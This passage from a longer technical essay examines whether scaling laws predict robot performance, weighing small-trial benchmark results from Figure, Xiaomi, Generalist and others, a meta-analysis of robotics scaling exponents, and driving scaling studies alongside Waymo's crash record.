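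Helix 02, Figure's previous model, did start from a vision-language model, so it is a useful second comparison. ifanr reports that the new model, Helix 2.5, matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data. Helix 02 reached that rate at a single site where Figure had collected training data, while Helix 2.5 reached it in 30 homes that were not in its training data. Matching the rate in new homes may be more impressive than doing so with less data, although the two models differ in several ways.

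Scoring only whole chores also makes the improvement look larger. Suppose a robot has to put away 14 toys, and its success with each toy is independent of the others. If it succeeds with each toy 84% of the time, it clears the room about 9% of the time (0.84^14). At 96% per toy, it clears the room about 56% of the time. Cutting the failure rate per toy from 16% to 4% therefore makes the robot about six times as likely to clear the room. Figure's percentages average three chores, so the rates in this example are not its real rates per toy.

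Figure also says it has found a scaling law for transfer from humans to robots. Koetsier reports that the law lets the company predict improvements before it pays for more computing power, but gives no formula. A formula can't be derived from the 9% and 56% alone, because many curves pass through two points. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the homes. If the video covered all 420 trials, each would average 34 seconds, which is too short to tidy a room, so it probably shows only some of them.

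Others in the industry say the robot does not generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That claim seems too strong for new homes and new towels, but it would be fair for new chores, which Figure did not test.

### GEN-1 and the choice of tasks

Generalist's GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task to reach 99% success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones.

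Generalist doesn't say how many trials produced these percentages, but it reports runs of more than 200 vacuum cleaners and more than 100 phones without human intervention. If 200 successes in a row were the whole test, the true failure rate would be below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker if the company picked the best stretch from a longer recording. A robot with a 98% success rate has about a 13% chance of packing its next 100 phones without a failure, so it would eventually produce such a run.

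The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks it attempted didn't reach 99%, but doesn't report how many or how the robot did on them. An average over tasks that did reach 99% is a poor guide to how well the robot would do on the next task a customer wants.

More data also doesn't fully explain the improvement over GEN-0. Generalist changed its training methods and the way the model runs on the robot, and it says GEN-1 is more accurately described as a system than a model. The result shows what the company can now achieve on three tasks, but it doesn't measure the effect of another 200,000 hours of data.

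### How much a few trials can show

Success rates from small tests are very uncertain. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 9 successes in 12 trials, p is 0.75 and the formula becomes (0.910 ± 0.293) / 1.320. The interval runs from 47% to 91%.

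Xiaomi may have run 12 trials per model for shoe storage. Guo and colleagues don't give the number, but the scores of their three model sizes, 58%, 75% and 92%, fit 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12. If so, even the difference between the smallest and largest models could be luck, since two equally good robots would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. But chance would almost never produce the rise from 0 to 9 successes with pretraining.

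The number of trials probably varied between tasks, because the sofa scores of 80% and 77% require at least 30 trials. The table assumes a total of 100 trials across all four tasks for each Xiaomi model and 420 for each Figure model. The margins are approximate 95% ranges for the difference between two models.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per model | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
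| Xiaomi, no pretraining and an eighth of the data | 26% and 53% | 100 (assumed) | 27 ± 13 |
| Xiaomi, half and all of the data | 69% and 75% | 100 (assumed) | 6 ± 12 |
| Xiaomi, 2.6 and 5 billion parameters | 61% and 75% | 100 (assumed) | 14 ± 13 |
| Xiaomi, 5 and 10 billion parameters | 75% and 79% | 100 (assumed) | 4 ± 12 |
| GigaAI, none and all of the human video | 50% and 65% | 80 | 15 ± 15 |
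| Figure, without and with Index | 9% and 56% | 420 (partly assumed) | 47 ± 5 |

Pretraining clearly helped Xiaomi's and Figure's robots, but the effect of Xiaomi's last doubling of data is much less certain. A team would need nearly 900 trials per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in success rate from 69% to 75%.

Robbyant may have run that many. Its main benchmark used 15 trials for each combination of task and robot. If the scaling experiment did the same, 25 tasks on three robots would make 1,125 trials per model. That could make its curve the most precise of the three, but the paper gives no table of the results.

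In GigaAI's experiment, successes rose from 40 to 52 out of 80 trials as the amount of human video increased to the full set, an average gain of three per step. The number rose at every step, which was probably partly luck. Even if the robot's true ability rose steadily, sampling error in independent trials would more often than not produce at least one step with no improvement. Progress scores also rose, from 69.4% to 87.5%, which gives some further reason to think the improvement is real.

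Trials in the same place can also succeed or fail together. Figure ran an average of 14 trials per home, and the robot might fail every time in a narrow bedroom. Treating all 420 trials as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 points around the 56%. If results within a home had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would be about 9 points. The wider margin hardly matters for a comparison with 9%, but it would matter a lot for telling 56% from 62%.

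These margins account only for chance variation between trials. Two training runs on the same data can also produce robots that perform differently, and Xiaomi, Robbyant and GigaAI appear to have trained only one model at each dataset size. Choosing a different set of four household tasks could change the average more than either of these.

Another of Xiaomi's tests shows how easily noise can hide or reverse a trend. Guo and colleagues trained their model on new tasks with two amounts of data and ran 10 trials per task. Success at refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60% with about four times as much data, according to Xiaomi Robotics' project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). That is a difference of one trial, which is weak evidence that the extra data made the robot worse, just as a rise of one trial would be weak evidence that it helped.

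### Why "no sign of saturation" is weaker than a scaling law

Guo and colleagues and Wu, Lu and colleagues both report no sign of saturation at 20,000 hours, meaning that performance was still rising at the end of the experiment. Performance that is levelling off towards a ceiling also keeps rising, but by less at each step. Guo and colleagues note that Xiaomi's gains shrank as the data grew.

Noise makes a plateau even harder to rule out. Suppose Xiaomi's robots had stopped improving at half the data, with a true success rate of 69%. With 100 trials per model, measured success would still rise by six points or more about 18% of the time.

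Average success can also keep rising after some tasks have stopped improving. GigaAI's full model is close to perfect at organising a tabletop, so almost all further improvement in its average must come from the other three tasks.

A scaling law makes a stronger claim because it gives a formula, which later results can contradict. Xiaomi Robotics says that success rises "steadily and predictably" but offers no formula to predict it with. Its results can't settle on one either. Two quite different power laws pass exactly through the failure rates at an eighth of the data (47%) and all of it (25%):

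| Curve | Exponent | Success at half the data | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error floor | 0.30 | 69% | 100% |
| Error floor of 15% | 0.56 | 70% | 85% |

Xiaomi measured about 69% at half the data, which fits both curves. Distinguishing them at that point would take more than 20,000 trials per model, and would still require assuming that one of these two shapes is right.

More data would separate the curves more easily than more trials would, because they move apart as the dataset grows. Xiaomi has already pretrained a model on five times as much data as it used in the scaling experiment. Giving that model the same further training and running it on the same four tasks would be a much better test of whether success is levelling off.

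## How results differ across task families

Every curve so far describes one task or an average over a few. Anyone making a forecast about robots in general has to assume that one curve applies to many tasks, including untested ones.

### An average over hundreds of papers

The broadest case for a common curve comes from Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*. Their first version covered 198 papers, and an enlarged one, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, covers 327. They looked for experiments in which researchers had varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation used in training. About a fifth of the original papers contained one. For each experiment they fitted a power law with a floor to the failure rate:

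failure rate = a × x^(−α) + c

Here x is whichever resource the researchers varied. The table gives the median exponents from the first version. The last column includes only fits with an R² above 0.7.

| What grew | Fits | Median exponent | Median among close fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, all results | 98 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Data, tested on familiar tasks | 15 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Data, tested on unfamiliar tasks | 27 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
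| Model size | 24 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Computation | 24 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The enlarged version lists 131 data-scaling fits, and their median exponent is also 0.22. At that exponent, halving the part of the failure rate above the floor takes about 23 times as much data. Familiar tasks need about 6 times as much and unfamiliar ones about 460 times. Counting only the close fits lowers the figure for unfamiliar tasks to 20 times.

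Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot performance improves faster with scale than language modelling does, but their comparison doesn't hold up well. For language models used in robotics, they give an exponent of 0.20 to 0.26 for model size, compared with 0.07 for ordinary language modelling. Their formula includes a floor below which error cannot fall, while the formula Kaplan's group used to get about 0.08 for language does not. Including a floor makes the exponent larger, and Hoffmann's group got 0.34 for language when they included one. The robot studies also measure failed tasks, while the language studies measure how badly a model predicts text.

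Sartor and Thompson's selection of results also favours improvement. They left out the tenth of experiments whose exponents fell outside 0 to 1, where performance either got worse with more resources or improved at an accelerating rate. They reasonably argue that neither pattern is a guide to the future, but leaving out the declines partly guarantees the finding that scale helps. Researchers are also probably less likely to publish flat curves, and finding papers through surveys, online lists, newsletters and news feeds, as Sartor and Thompson did, wouldn't correct for that.

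Most of the experiments had only a few data points, as the researchers acknowledge, so a high R² may mean very little. Eighteen of the 131 data fits have an R² of 1.00.

The floors are a clearer sign of trouble. In 92 of the 131 fits, c is negative, which implies that the robot will eventually fail less than 0% of the time. One of them is:

failure rate = 158.69 × D^(−0.10) − 54

This fitted curve reaches zero failures at around 50,000 demonstrations and then falls below zero. The choice of floor also changes the exponent, which has a median of 0.15 among the fits with a negative floor and 0.33 among the rest. The overall median of 0.22 therefore depends partly on how often the fitting wrongly produced a negative floor.

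A third of the data fits come from one paper on CLIPort, a system for a simulated tabletop robot. Its exponents range from 0.01 to 0.84 across tasks and methods. Sartor and Thompson separate results by task group only for the computation fits, all 24 of which come from one paper on simulated household tasks. With the same training method, the exponent was 0.52 for tasks in a kitchen and 0.11 for tasks in a study.

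The meta-analysis is decent evidence that more resources usually help and that the gains usually shrink as resources grow. But its median exponent summarizes experiments with different robots, definitions of success and units of data, so it isn't an estimate for any particular task.

### One hundred tasks, one model

Testing a single model on many tasks avoids most of these problems. GM-100 is a set of 100 tabletop tasks for real two-armed robots. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested LingBot-VLA on it after pretraining the model on about 20,000 hours of data and training it further on 130 demonstrations for each task on each robot. Across four types of robot, the better version of the model averaged 16.9% success and 35.2% progress.

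Very few tasks had success rates near the average. On the AgileX, one of the robots, the model never succeeded at 44 of the 100 tasks. It succeeded at least 80% of the time on six, including one where it never failed. Zero successes in 15 trials is consistent with a true success rate as high as 20%, so some of the 44 may be difficult rather than impossible for the model. The robot typically got about two thirds of the way through one of them, but made no progress on others.

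A task stuck at zero has no exponent to estimate, because its success rate does not improve. The average also could not exceed 56% if those 44 tasks stayed at zero, however well the robot did on the rest.

Difficulty also depended on the robot. Task 91 had a success rate of 7% on the AgileX, 47% on the Agibot G1 and 93% on the Galaxea R1Pro. Anyone forecasting success on this task would need to specify the robot.

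Results on individual tasks can also change a lot while the average barely moves. Wu, Lu and colleagues trained two versions of LingBot-VLA, one of them with added depth information. On the Galaxea robot, the average success rate was 18.9% without depth and 21.0% with it. The version with depth did much better on task 91 (93% versus 13%) and task 18 (73% versus 0%), but worse on task 92 (0% versus 47%). Chance in 15 trials can't explain the largest of these differences, though variation between training runs might.

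### Familiar skills in new combinations

RoboCasa365 is a simulated kitchen benchmark that sorts its 50 test tasks by how much they resemble the training data. Eighteen are single skills, such as closing a fridge. Another 16 combine skills in ways found in the training data, and the last 16 combine them in new ways. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports success rates of 80%, 57% and 32% on the three groups.

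Newer systems have scored higher, but their developers prepared them for the test in different ways. *Axiom-0* (2026) refines the same general kind of policy. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) describes a model trained further on the test tasks themselves. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), from the company StellarEdge AI, describes software that lets GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control a robot without any demonstrations. The table starts with ABot-M0.6, the best model before Xiaomi's.

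| System | Single skills | Familiar combinations | New combinations | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0.6 | 79% | 48% | 8% | 47% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80% | 57% | 32% | 57% |
| Axiom-0 | 86% | 60% | 38% | 62% |
| Riemann-1.0, trained on the test tasks | 74% | 56% | 56% | 63% |
| Auriga, with GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 68% | 58% | 73% |

The overall score rose by 11 points from ABot-M0.6 to Xiaomi's model. Almost three quarters of that gain came from tasks that test new combinations, while scores on single-skill tasks barely changed. Extending the overall trend would therefore mostly extend the trend for new combinations, where progress will also slow at some point.

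The Riemann-1.0 result helps explain why new combinations are hard. Once the model had trained on the test tasks, the gap between the two kinds of combination disappeared. Two other models in the same test also had almost no gap. The "new" tasks therefore don't seem harder in themselves. Xiaomi's model did worse on them because it had to reuse its skills in an order nobody had shown it.

Practice can improve this kind of reuse without changing the robot model. In *EmbodiedRSI*, Song, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept their robot model fixed and had a second system write code and skills around it, using trial runs in simulation to decide what to keep. The combined system scored 71% on new combinations and 77% overall. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Xiaomi's model, which had no such practice, even though the practice runs used different random seeds from the test.

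Results also vary within these groups. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports results for individual tasks, each from 50 attempts. Among single skills, its model turned on an electric kettle in 90% of attempts but turned off a stove in only 46%. Among familiar combinations, it soaked a pan in 78% of attempts and packed identical lunches in 6%.

### What makes a family of tasks hard

RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, groups its 42 tasks by the ability each is meant to test. Its results suggest that a task family's difficulty and scaling exponent can vary between kinds of robot system.

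The table compares Xiaomi's model with GPT-6 Astra under three kinds of control. With basic controls, GPT-6 Astra controlled where the robot's hands moved, one step at a time. Auriga added 3D measurements, previews of each movement and checks while the arm moved. In the last column, the simulator moved the objects as the model directed, without using the arm. This separates deciding what to do from carrying it out. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from five attempts per task and Xiaomi's from the full benchmark.

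| RoboDojo group | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | GPT-6 Astra, basic controls | GPT-6 Astra, Auriga | GPT-6 Astra, no arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects and layouts | 17% | 32% | 43% | 82% |
| Precision | 19% | 3% | 50% | 65% |
| Long sequences | 24% | 8% | 45% | 70% |
| Memory | 7% | 41% | 90% | 97% |
| Open-ended instructions | 4% | 30% | 68% | 68% |
| Average of the five groups | 14% | 23% | 59% | 76% |

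Xiaomi's model did worst on memory and open-ended instructions, the two task groups where GPT-6 Astra did best with Auriga. Xiaomi's model did best on precision and long sequences, where GPT-6 Astra did worst with basic controls. These opposite results suggest that the groups have no natural order of difficulty.

**Precision and contact** tasks mostly test whether the arm can carry out a good plan. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 65% of the precision attempts when it didn't need the arm and in 3% when it did. *Auriga Technical Report* describes arms that miss a grasp by a few millimetres, drop the object on the way or hit the rim of a container. Better measurement and checking raised precision success to 50% with no extra robot demonstrations. The peg experiments showed that tighter tolerances can also lower the scaling exponent for imitation, so this family is likely to scale badly if the only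 remedy is more demonstrations.

Cloth and paper add another difficulty, because they change shape when the robot touches them and no single position describes where they are. Pretraining seems to help with these materials. When Xiaomi's researchers gave three models about ten hours of demonstrations of loading paper into a printer, their new model succeeded in 70% of trials and the better of the two older ones in 20%. The difference is large, even though each model had only ten trials.

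On memory tasks, a model's design can limit performance. A robot can't remember which box held a key if its model sees only the current image. Xiaomi's model had no record of earlier observations in this test. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which did have one, scored 12% on memory, almost twice Xiaomi's score, although it did worse on every other group. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 7% and suggests the same cause. More demonstrations would do little to improve the memory scores of a model without such a record, and a curve fitted to those scores would be nearly flat until someone changed the design.

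Results on open-ended instructions are nearly the opposite of those on precision tasks. GPT-6 Astra did equally well with and without the arm, so it was probably limited by how well it understood the request or planned what to do. Text and images from the web may teach these skills better than recordings of hand movements.

The effect of task length is harder to interpret. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) attributes a large part of its models' RoboDojo failures to long tasks, and suggests a longer context window, the amount of recent history a model can take in. Yet Xiaomi's model did best on the long-sequence group. A policy that acts on the current image doesn't run out of room for its history, though it still has to get every stage right. The long tasks may also have easier stages. The groups are named for what their designers meant to test,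 but any one task makes several demands at once.

Some systems also succeed more often when they can issue more commands per attempt. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) describes RoboDawn, which uses a vision-language model to direct a robot. After one demonstration, RoboDawn succeeded in 31% of RoboDojo attempts with a limit of 60 commands and 47% with a limit of 240. With no demonstrations, the same increase in the limit raised success from 24% to 36%.

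RoboDojo scores have risen very quickly this way. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5% with basic controls, higher than every pretrained policy listed at the time. Auriga then reached 57.7% on the full benchmark with the same model. Its developers had used failures on RoboDojo tasks to improve their software, and the simulation paused while the model was reasoning, so a real robot might do worse. GPT-6 Astra also ran at a higher reasoning effort with Auriga than with the basic controls. But a curve of success against hours of robot data could not have predicted this rise, because the amount of robot data didn't change.

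### Walking and the number of robot bodies

These curves apply even less to walking and running, which developers largely teach through reinforcement learning in simulation, as Figure did with its humanoid. The simulator can easily check whether a robot moved forward and stayed upright, and the contact that matters most is between its feet and the ground. Developers can therefore add practice by buying more computation, without paying anyone to demonstrate walking, so hours of demonstrations would be a poor measure of how much such a robot has learned.

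The variety of robot bodies used in training may predict performance better than the amount of data. In 2025, Bo Ai and colleagues generated about a thousand simulated robots with different shapes, limbs and joints, and trained walking policies on random subsets of them. Policies trained on more bodies did better on bodies they had never controlled. Adding bodies helped much more than adding data from the same bodies. The policy trained on the full set worked on two real robots, one with four legs and one with two, without further training.

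The evidence that robot variety helps is weaker for handling objects. Shi and colleagues found that a model pretrained on one type of robot adapted to others about as well as a model pretrained on many. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Ai's group, which tested robots with no training on the new body, whereas Shi and colleagues allowed further training. Changing a robot's legs also changes the whole problem of walking, while two different robot arms can often move a cup along the same path. Still, a scaling curve for the number of robot bodies can't be converted into one for hours of towel folding. Sartor and Thompson give no separate exponent for walking.

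### How an average can misdate every task

Suppose a robot is learning two tasks and initially fails at each 60% of the time. Its failure rate follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5 on task A and 0.1 on task B, and neither rate has a floor. A researcher measures both rates at four dataset sizes but fits a single power law to their average.

| Data, relative to the start | Task A failures | Task B failures | Average | Curve fitted to the average |
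|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 30% | 52% | 41% | 43% |
| 16 | 15% | 45% | 30% | 31% |
| 64 | 7.5% | 40% | 24% | 23% |

The fitted curve has an exponent of 0.22, the same as the median in the meta-analysis, and an R² of 0.99. It stays within two percentage points of the average, so the researcher could not tell from the chart that the average combines two very different tasks.

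Now suppose the researcher wants to know when the robot will succeed 95% of the time, and the dataset doubles every year.

| What reaches 95% success | Data needed, relative to the start | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 144 times | 7 |
| Fitted curve | about 55,000 times | 16 |
| True average of the two tasks | about 61 million times | 26 |
| Task B | about 62 billion times | 36 |

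The forecast of 16 years is nine years too late for task A and 20 years too early for task B. It is also ten years too early for the average it was fitted to, because the sum of two power laws with different exponents isn't a power law. At first both tasks contribute to the improvement, but task A soon has few failures left to remove, and the average increasingly follows task B.

A benchmark's overall score depends on how its tasks are weighted. *HexaShell* (2026) explains that RoboDojo averages the tasks within each group and then averages the five groups. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* counts six memory tasks and twelve tasks for new objects and layouts, so each memory task has twice the weight of each of those twelve. Different weights would give a different curve and a different forecast date from the same robot trials.

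Fitting each task separately would avoid the problem in this example, and some researchers now publish the per-task results this requires. *Ego4WAM* (2026) varies the length and variety of its training video and reports every RoboDojo task, including those that stayed at zero. But separate curves need many more trials. With 64 times the original data, task A fails 7.5% of the time, so a test of 20 trials has about a one in five chance of recording no failures. A failure rate of zero can't be shown on a logarithmic plot, so that test would give no usable point for the task closest to being solved.

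## Evidence from self-driving cars and deployed robots

Driving is the physical task with the most recorded data, so it offers early evidence of what more data might do for other robots. Companies have also run driverless cars on public roads for years, under rules that require them to report crashes.

### Scaling curves for driving

The largest study comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Their models don't see camera images. They receive a processed description of the road, the traffic lights and the last five seconds of movement, and predict where eight road users will go over the next 11 seconds. The researchers trained 84 models and fitted a formula to the lowest loss at each level of computation, C:

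loss = a × C^(−α) + c

This law describes the effect of computation, not data alone, because model size and the number of training examples increased together. With ten times the computation, the best combination had about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples. Including the floor, c, made the formula fit much better. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know whether the floor reflects real unpredictability in traffic or the limits of their data and scene descriptions.

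At NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, varied the data directly, from 16 to 8,192 hours. Their end-to-end model turns camera images straight into a planned path. They measured how far the end of that path, three seconds ahead, was from where the human driver had actually gone. With the largest error set to 1, they got:

error = 1.358 × D^(−0.396) + 0.543

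With D in hours, the formula gives an error of 0.581 at 8,192 hours. Nearly all of that is the floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited data, so more data could reduce the error by at most about 6.6%. Naumann and colleagues calculate that a 1% reduction would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% reduction about 273,000. But much of this floor seems to come from the model rather than from driving itself, because a version with a larger image network reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours.

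They also checked their forecasts, which few robot studies have done. They fitted curves to the results up to 2,048 hours, then used them to calculate how much data it would take to reach the errors measured at 4,096 and 8,192 hours. The curves gave 2,593 and 4,793 hours, both about 40% too low. For turns, the curve gave 2,789 hours instead of 8,192, so extrapolating to four times the fitted data underestimated the amount needed by a factor of about three.

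A third study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used 4 million short demonstrations, totalling over 30,000 hours, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. It fitted a power law without a floor and got an exponent of 0.188, so halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports a higher exponent, 0.74, for models that generate driving video. But D there is the amount of footage the model processed during training, which can count the same hour many times.

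### Whether lower error meant better driving

All these laws describe a model's error measured on recorded drives. Driving researchers call this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a car, usually in simulation, and its decisions affect the situations it faces next.

| Study | Error on recorded drives | Driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Power law in computation, with a floor | Failures kept falling as computation grew |
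| Naumann and colleagues | Exponent of 0.40 for data, with a floor | No improvement after 256 hours of data |
| Zheng, Yang and colleagues | Exponent of 0.19 for data, no floor | Scores rose, but not as a power law |

NVIDIA's result is the most discouraging. The car had to stay on a highway with little traffic, and it left the drivable area after about a kilometre on average. Training on 32 times as much data did not change that distance, although error on recorded drives kept falling. Naumann and colleagues partly attribute this to small errors compounding in imitation learning.

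In Li Auto's simulator, scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with data. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, but their improvement slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Scores for obeying traffic rules went up and down. The simulated tests covered only 100 scenes, which didn't match those in the open-loop test, so some of the disagreement between the two sets of results may come from the tests themselves.

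Waymo's models did improve with scale in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues ran 30-second scenarios and counted a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell along a curve like the one for loss. They suggest that earlier studies found no such agreement because those studies compared models of different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale. That can't be the full explanation, since NVIDIA and Li Auto also scaled up a single design. Waymo's simulator also gave its models clean scene descriptions, while NVIDIA's supplied artificial images. Waymo's measure counts driving too slowly as a failure, just like a crash, so it tests how well the car imitates people more than how safely it drives. The researchers say their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for these failures.

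Across different designs, open-loop scores predict overall driving performance fairly well but safety poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight methods on two benchmarks. A combined open-loop score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance in simulation, but the collision component of that score had a correlation of only 0.45. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the highest error on recorded drives also drove worst, but the one with the lowest error did not drive best. One reason for the mismatch, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that open-loop tests often penalise good alternatives to what the human driver did. Another is that cars in a recording can't react to the model's driving.

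### Driverless miles and crash rates

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of people driving in the same places. The table also includes two earlier Waymo updates, one at about 170 million miles and one at 220 million (Waymo, 2026).

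| Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| Over 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human crash rates come from police records for ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo adjusts these rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and, in the last column, for unreported injuries.

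Other studies have found similar results. In a 2024 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and others at Waymo compared the company's first 7.1 million miles with human driving and found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims. The reduction was still 90% when the researchers compared Waymo only with newer human-driven cars that have modern driver-assistance systems, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

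The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to count the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

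Results for single cities depend heavily on the method. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco, but IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in all police-reportable crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes and use different human baselines.

Even the independent studies rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, which the company publishes voluntarily. Its competitors must report crashes but not miles, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any of them. The finding that driverless cars are safer than people therefore applies only to Waymo.

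The figure for serious injuries is also imprecise because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo says it had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Even if the human rate is exactly right, 3 crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Each extra crash would lower the figure by 1.7 points, so the rise from 92% to 95% could easily be due to chance.

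### Why deployment figures are not a scaling curve

Calculating a scaling exponent from Waymo's crash record and mileage gives a meaningless result. Its injury-crash rate was 80% below the human rate after 7.1 million miles and 82% below it after 271 million. A power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of about 0.03, which would mean that more driving experience barely reduces crashes.

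Driverless miles measure how far the cars have driven in traffic, not how much data they were trained on. Baniodeh and colleagues used no data from miles in which the car drove itself. The crash counts also include collisions that better driving might not prevent, since a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. Of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles.

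Waymo's driving task also kept changing. The company began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. That month, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed it to operate well beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). It now operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A new city changes both the roads and the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. But its reduction relative to human drivers is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, mainly because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

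A Waymo car depends on trained software, maps, several kinds of sensor, limits on where it may go, and staff who can help it remotely. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT says that Waymo changes its software and vehicles so often that data from past miles may not reflect how safe today's cars are. California also adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations in April 2026. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of its safety record comes from training data.

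Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe than it is. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

### Why rare events matter

In NVIDIA's driving recordings, the car was keeping to its lane 91.8% of the time, so the average error mostly measures lane keeping. When Naumann and colleagues added side cameras, the average error hardly changed, even though error on lane changes and turns fell by 4% to 5%.

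The average error can also fall while errors in rare situations grow. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 recorded moments are ordinary, with an error of 1 metre, and the other is unusual, with an error of 5 metres. Adding more ordinary data reduces the error in ordinary moments to 0.9 metres, but the error in the unusual one doubles to 10 metres. The average error still falls by 9%, although the car has become much worse in the situation most likely to cause a crash.

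Collecting more driving data indiscriminately is a slow way to capture rare events. The recordings in Waymo's scaling study cover 5.6 million miles. In a random sample of that size, an event that happens once in a million miles would appear about six times, and one that happens once in ten million would more likely than not be missing. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, so it would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about four times a week.

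Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied what driving models learn as their training data grows. In their simulator, an imitation model's performance began to level off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. They then used simple classifiers to extract the model's predictions of where other cars would go from its internal state. With more data, models got better at ignoring distant cars, but in near-collisions they still detected the dangerous car too late. Correcting the mistaken prediction inside the model made its planned path safer, which suggests that the late prediction was a cause of the danger.

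Targeted data helps much more than ordinary data. Zheng, Yang and colleagues chose two kinds of scenario that their model handled badly and doubled the number of examples of each, while keeping the total amount of data the same. Error in those scenarios fell by 10% to 17%. By their scaling law, doubling the entire dataset would reduce average error by about 12%. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen demonstrations therefore reduced error in those scenarios about as much as millions of ordinary ones would be expected to reduce average error.

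This works only if developers know which situations to look for, and even then it may not be enough. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to drive around police cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents had led to restrictions in May. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones, as Sataua reports. The recordings in Waymo's scaling study include construction zones and emergency vehicles, so if the company trained its deployed cars on similar data, having some examples of these situations was not enough to prevent the failures.

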